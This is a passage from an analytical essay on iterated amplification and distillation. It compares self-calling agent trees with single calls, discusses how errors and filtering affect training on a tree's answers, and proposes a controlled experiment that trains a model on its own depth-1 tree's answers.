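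Gandhi and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training one agent to work alone and another to delegate, on the same tasks. On crafting tasks harder than any in training, the lone agent succeeded 20% of the time and the delegating agent 88%, although each task fitted in either agent's context. On 50 questions that needed chains of web searches, the rates were 24% and 40%. On questions that both answered correctly, the delegating agent averaged 121 steps and 233 seconds, while the lone agent averaged five steps and 13 seconds. Gandhi and colleagues did not try to close that gap in steps and time by training the lone agent on the delegating agent's answers.

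A model can improve on a single call by attempting the whole question several times, without splitting it. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, make eight complete attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs from real software. A single attempt solved 67.0% of the problems. At least one of the eight attempts was right on 79.0%, and a system that compared the attempts and picked one solved 76.4%. So a tree that beats one call may still do no better than repeated whole attempts that use the same amount of computation.

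### A second level of calls

The induction implies that, if training is exact, a coordinator that calls the first-round agent gives the same answers as the depth-2 tree. Running the depth-2 tree therefore predicts the results of the second round under perfect training, as long as every node has the same coordinator.

Success at depth 2 doesn't show whether distillation could train an agent to do as well in a single call. GPT-5's score on OOLONG-Pairs rose with each level of calls, so deeper trees would provide better answers to train on. But the distilled agent would have to categorise the entries in an unseen list of about 32,000 tokens and find every matching pair in one call, a task on which GPT-5 alone scores close to zero. Nobody knows how much of that ability training could add, and in Yu and colleagues' experiment on school mathematics, training added almost nothing.

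The GPT-5 results also don't quite meet the condition about coordinators, because GPT-5-mini coordinated the work below the top of the tree. If a developer distilled the depth-1 answers into GPT-5-mini, each subanswer in the next round would reflect GPT-5's coordination, so the results might be better than those of the depth-2 tree Zhang and colleagues ran.

Yang and colleagues' work on unfamiliar problems gives another reason for caution about transfer. They prove that a model can perfectly predict complete written calculations like those in its training and still fail when given one of the subproblems by itself, because it has learned where in the text the answer tends to appear. An agent trained on transcripts of the tree could fail in the same way, since the coordinator will ask it the subquestions on their own in the next round.

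Failure at depth 2 is stronger evidence than success. In Wang's test, DeepSeek found the hidden phrase less often with each level of calls. If training copied the tree exactly, the agent would be right 85% of the time after one round and 70% after two. Improving the training would only make the agent reproduce the tree's mistakes more closely. Anyone who expects distillation to work with this coordinator needs a reason to think the trained agent would be more accurate than the tree.

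Wang's samples were small, so the forecast may be inaccurate. It also applies to only one coordinator. Gandhi and colleagues' trained model did well with much deeper calls, and they contrast their work with Wang's.

Deep calls don't have to end in the loops that Wang saw, either. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) reports on 14,148 runs of a self-calling system named DOLORES. The deepest level reached in a run averaged 2.9. Only 12 runs went deeper than ten levels, and all 12 finished. Finishing is easier than answering correctly, which these figures don't measure.

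### Whether training would mend the faults

A defender of distillation could reply that Wang's failures come from formats and prompts, which are easy to fix, and some of them clearly do. In Wang's first runs with Kimi, every answer at both depths failed because the software that reads the model's output was not written to handle reasoning text. A short function that removes this text solved the problem. Zhang and colleagues found that worked examples in the prompt greatly improved GPT-5's scores on OOLONG and its first attempt at splitting the task, even when the examples were unrelated to the task.

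But distillation does not make these repairs. It trains the agent on whatever final answer the tree returned, so if Kimi returned a line of Python, the agent would learn to return lines of Python. The developer has to repair the coordinator first and then run the tree again. This is consistent with the claim, which leaves the choice of coordinator open. But the repaired coordinator has a different tree, and someone still has to measure how well that tree performs at depth 2.

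DeepSeek's list of nuclear magic numbers is a worse kind of failure, because the format was fine and the content was wrong.

Training could also leave out the tree's bad answers. There is good evidence for this approach. Yu and colleagues' judge, trained on filtered data, outperformed the procedure that produced the data, and Shin and colleagues' model learned to carry digits once they had removed the faulty sums. The agent then learns from a selection of the tree's answers, so the forecast from the depth-2 tree need not hold for it. This works only if the filter can recognise bad answers. A check on format, for example, would have removed Kimi's Python but kept DeepSeek's magic numbers.

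Sunkaraneni and colleagues give a way to estimate what a weak filter can do. Suppose a judge that sees a good and a bad answer picks the good one with probability ½ + σ. If its comparisons err independently, the majority verdict of r comparisons is wrong with probability at most

e^(−2rσ²).

About 185 comparisons bring this bound down to 5% when σ is 0.09, and about 936 do so when σ is 0.04. Both values come from their measurements of one judge on a fixed set of attempted software repairs. When the judge could see more of the surrounding code, σ rose from 0.04 to 0.09, and the share of the possible gain that the system captured rose from 24% to 40%. So a filter improves when it has more relevant information, and repeating a weak judgment also helps. As with voting, the calculation no longer holds if the judge has learned something false, and this risk is especially high when the judge is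 a copy of the agent.

A filter can also remove too much. If the tree fails on most of the hard questions, the remaining examples will be mostly easy, and the agent will get little practice at the depth the round was meant to add.

Slowness is the weakest objection to distillation. DeepSeek took minutes at depth 2 to produce an answer a few words long, but only those words would enter the training data, so the trained agent wouldn't repeat the loops and rechecking. Generating the training data would still take a lot of computing time. Iterated amplification never runs the second level, so the relevant figure is the 89.3 seconds at depth 1, or about 103 days of running time for 100,000 questions, which can be spread over many machines. Slowness is a harder problem when the question itself needs a lot of computation. The agent must then find a quicker method or write a longer chain of thought,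 and with a longer chain its computation per answer would no longer be fixed.

### Scaffolding and ability

Scaffolding is the software around a fixed model. In the days of Claude 3.5, an Anthropic model released in 2024, people argued online about whether scaffolding can add ability that the model lacks. One participant argued that it can only bring out what a model can already do in some strong sense. On this view, if a model is far below human level at scientific research, no amount of scaffolding that a complexity theorist would call reasonable will close the gap. Closing it would require changing the model so that it has a different distribution of outputs.

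The other participant replied that this could not be strictly right, because chain of thought provably increases what a transformer can compute. An agent that writes research papers would also do worse if it could not search the literature.

The sceptic accepted both points but gave them little weight. The sceptic counted chain of thought as a change of distribution that could be made only once, and the outputs that still failed to impress had already been written with it. Giving the model other people's research to read was another trick of this kind. In an extreme case, a prompt could contain the full solution to a problem, but then somebody would have done the work before the model started. The sceptic thought the hard parts of research were choosing hypotheses worth testing and drawing the right conclusion from the results, which even very able people find hard to teach. The other participant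 saw most research as recombining existing ideas, where searching widely and making many low-effort attempts could make up for weaker judgment.

The theorems of Yang and colleagues extend the reply from chain of thought to trees, but they show only that suitable weights exist. A particular released model may not have them.

If a solution takes ten steps and the model proposes a correct next step one time in five, a complete attempt succeeds about once in ten million tries. Most people would say the model lacks the ability to solve the problem. But if the software collects 30 proposals for each step and keeps a correct one, each step has a 99.9% chance of at least one correct proposal, and all ten steps succeed with a probability of about 98.8%, using 300 proposals in all. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove a general version of this result. It requires that a useful proposal have a real chance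 of appearing at every step, and that there be a way to recognise it when it does. Sceptics in effect deny that either condition holds in research.

Iterated amplification is hard to place in this dispute because it uses scaffolding to produce a changed model. By the induction, exact training gives that model the answers of a deep tree built from the original parts. If no tree of the original model, however large, could do the research, exact distillation won't supply the missing ability. If a very large tree could do it, the sceptic is still right that the scaffolding would be unreasonable, but distillation is designed to avoid running that tree. Results from trees with one to three levels of calls can't distinguish these two cases.

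### The missing experiment

The direct test is to train a model on the answers of its own depth-1 tree, run one level of calls to the trained model, and compare the result with a depth-2 tree of the original model. No published experiment appears to have run this test with a language model that calls itself and chooses its own subquestions.

Shin and colleagues came closest in 2026, but they supplied the plans for splitting. *The Single-Multi Evolution Loop for Self-Improving Model Collaboration Systems* (2026) has the right kind of loop. Several language models answer together, each trains on the joint answers, and the improved models then collaborate again. But the models differ, and the method does not rely on copies of one model answering subquestions. The paper also finds that the group is sometimes too far ahead of a single model for distillation to work well, especially in the early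 rounds, a problem that would matter here too.

*AgentArk* (2026) trains a single model on debates among several agents, including their reasoning as well as their conclusions, and reports that the model improves. This supports the idea that one model can learn from a group, but the agents debate the whole question instead of dividing it into parts. *LADDER* (Simonds and Yoshiyama, 2025) raised a small Llama model's accuracy on university-level integrals from 1% to 82% by having it write easier versions of hard problems, then easier versions of those, and learn by solving them. The easier integrals served as practice, whereas a coordinator would use their answers to solve the harder one.

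The missing experiment could go as follows:

1. Choose questions with known answers on which the original model's depth-2 tree clearly beats its depth-1 tree.
2. Run the depth-1 tree on a large training set that includes the subquestions the coordinator tends to ask. Keep only the questions and final answers.
3. Train a copy of the model on these pairs to get X(1).
4. On new questions, let the original coordinator call X(1), and compare its answers with those of the depth-2 tree.
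5. Train X(2) on the answers of the coordinator with X(1), and compare one call to X(2) with the same depth-2 tree.

The coordinator must be a frozen copy of the original model with the same instructions throughout. If training changed the coordinator too, an improvement could come from better splitting of questions. A depth-2 tree is still small enough to run for this comparison.

The experiment would also measure how errors grow. The coordinator gets its subanswers from X(1) in one system and from depth-1 trees in the other. If X(1) disagrees with the depth-1 tree on 4% of subquestions, and the two systems then disagree on 6% of final answers, then k, the number of errors each error causes in the next round, is about 1.5. At that rate, the process would not stay accurate for long. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so the researchers would need to run the depth-2 tree twice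 to learn how often its answers differ between runs.

The experiment would need several controls. One would give the original model as much computation as the tree uses, but have it make complete attempts at the problem and use a selector to choose among them, as Sunkaraneni and colleagues did. Another would train a copy of the model on answers it produced without dividing the problem, using the same filter and number of examples, because this kind of training explained much of the improvement in Yu and colleagues' letter-joining task. A third would train the network on correct answers, as Christiano and colleagues did for comparison, to show how much it can learn at all. Limiting the length of each call would keep the agent from doing the tree's work in its chain of thought.

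The original model should also get many attempts at the hardest questions, as in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*. In that experiment, the original model seemed unable to solve some types of problem only because it had been given too few attempts. A rise from zero on deep questions after training would therefore be weak evidence of a new ability.

| Outcome | What it would mean for the claim |
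|---|---|
| The coordinator with X(1) matches the depth-2 tree, and one call to X(2) does too | Strong support: training has replaced two levels of the tree |
| X(1) matches the depth-1 tree, but the coordinator with X(1) falls short of the depth-2 tree | Against repetition: X(1) probably fails on the coordinator's subquestions, or small errors spread |
| X(1) is hardly better than the original model | Against transfer on these questions |
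| The copy trained on undivided answers does as well as X(1) | The improvement does not depend on splitting questions |
| The coordinator with X(1) beats the depth-2 tree | Good for the method, but filtering or generalisation has done more than copy the tree |

A negative result would be easiest to interpret if the copy trained on correct answers succeeded. That would show that the network can represent the answers, so the problem would be in the tree's answers or the training set. If that copy also failed, the questions may need more computation than one call of the permitted length can do.

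A positive result would cover two rounds on one kind of question. Gandhi and colleagues note that their tasks mostly split into smaller versions of the same task, so the most informative extension would use subquestions of a different kind from the main question, as in the comparison of transit plans.
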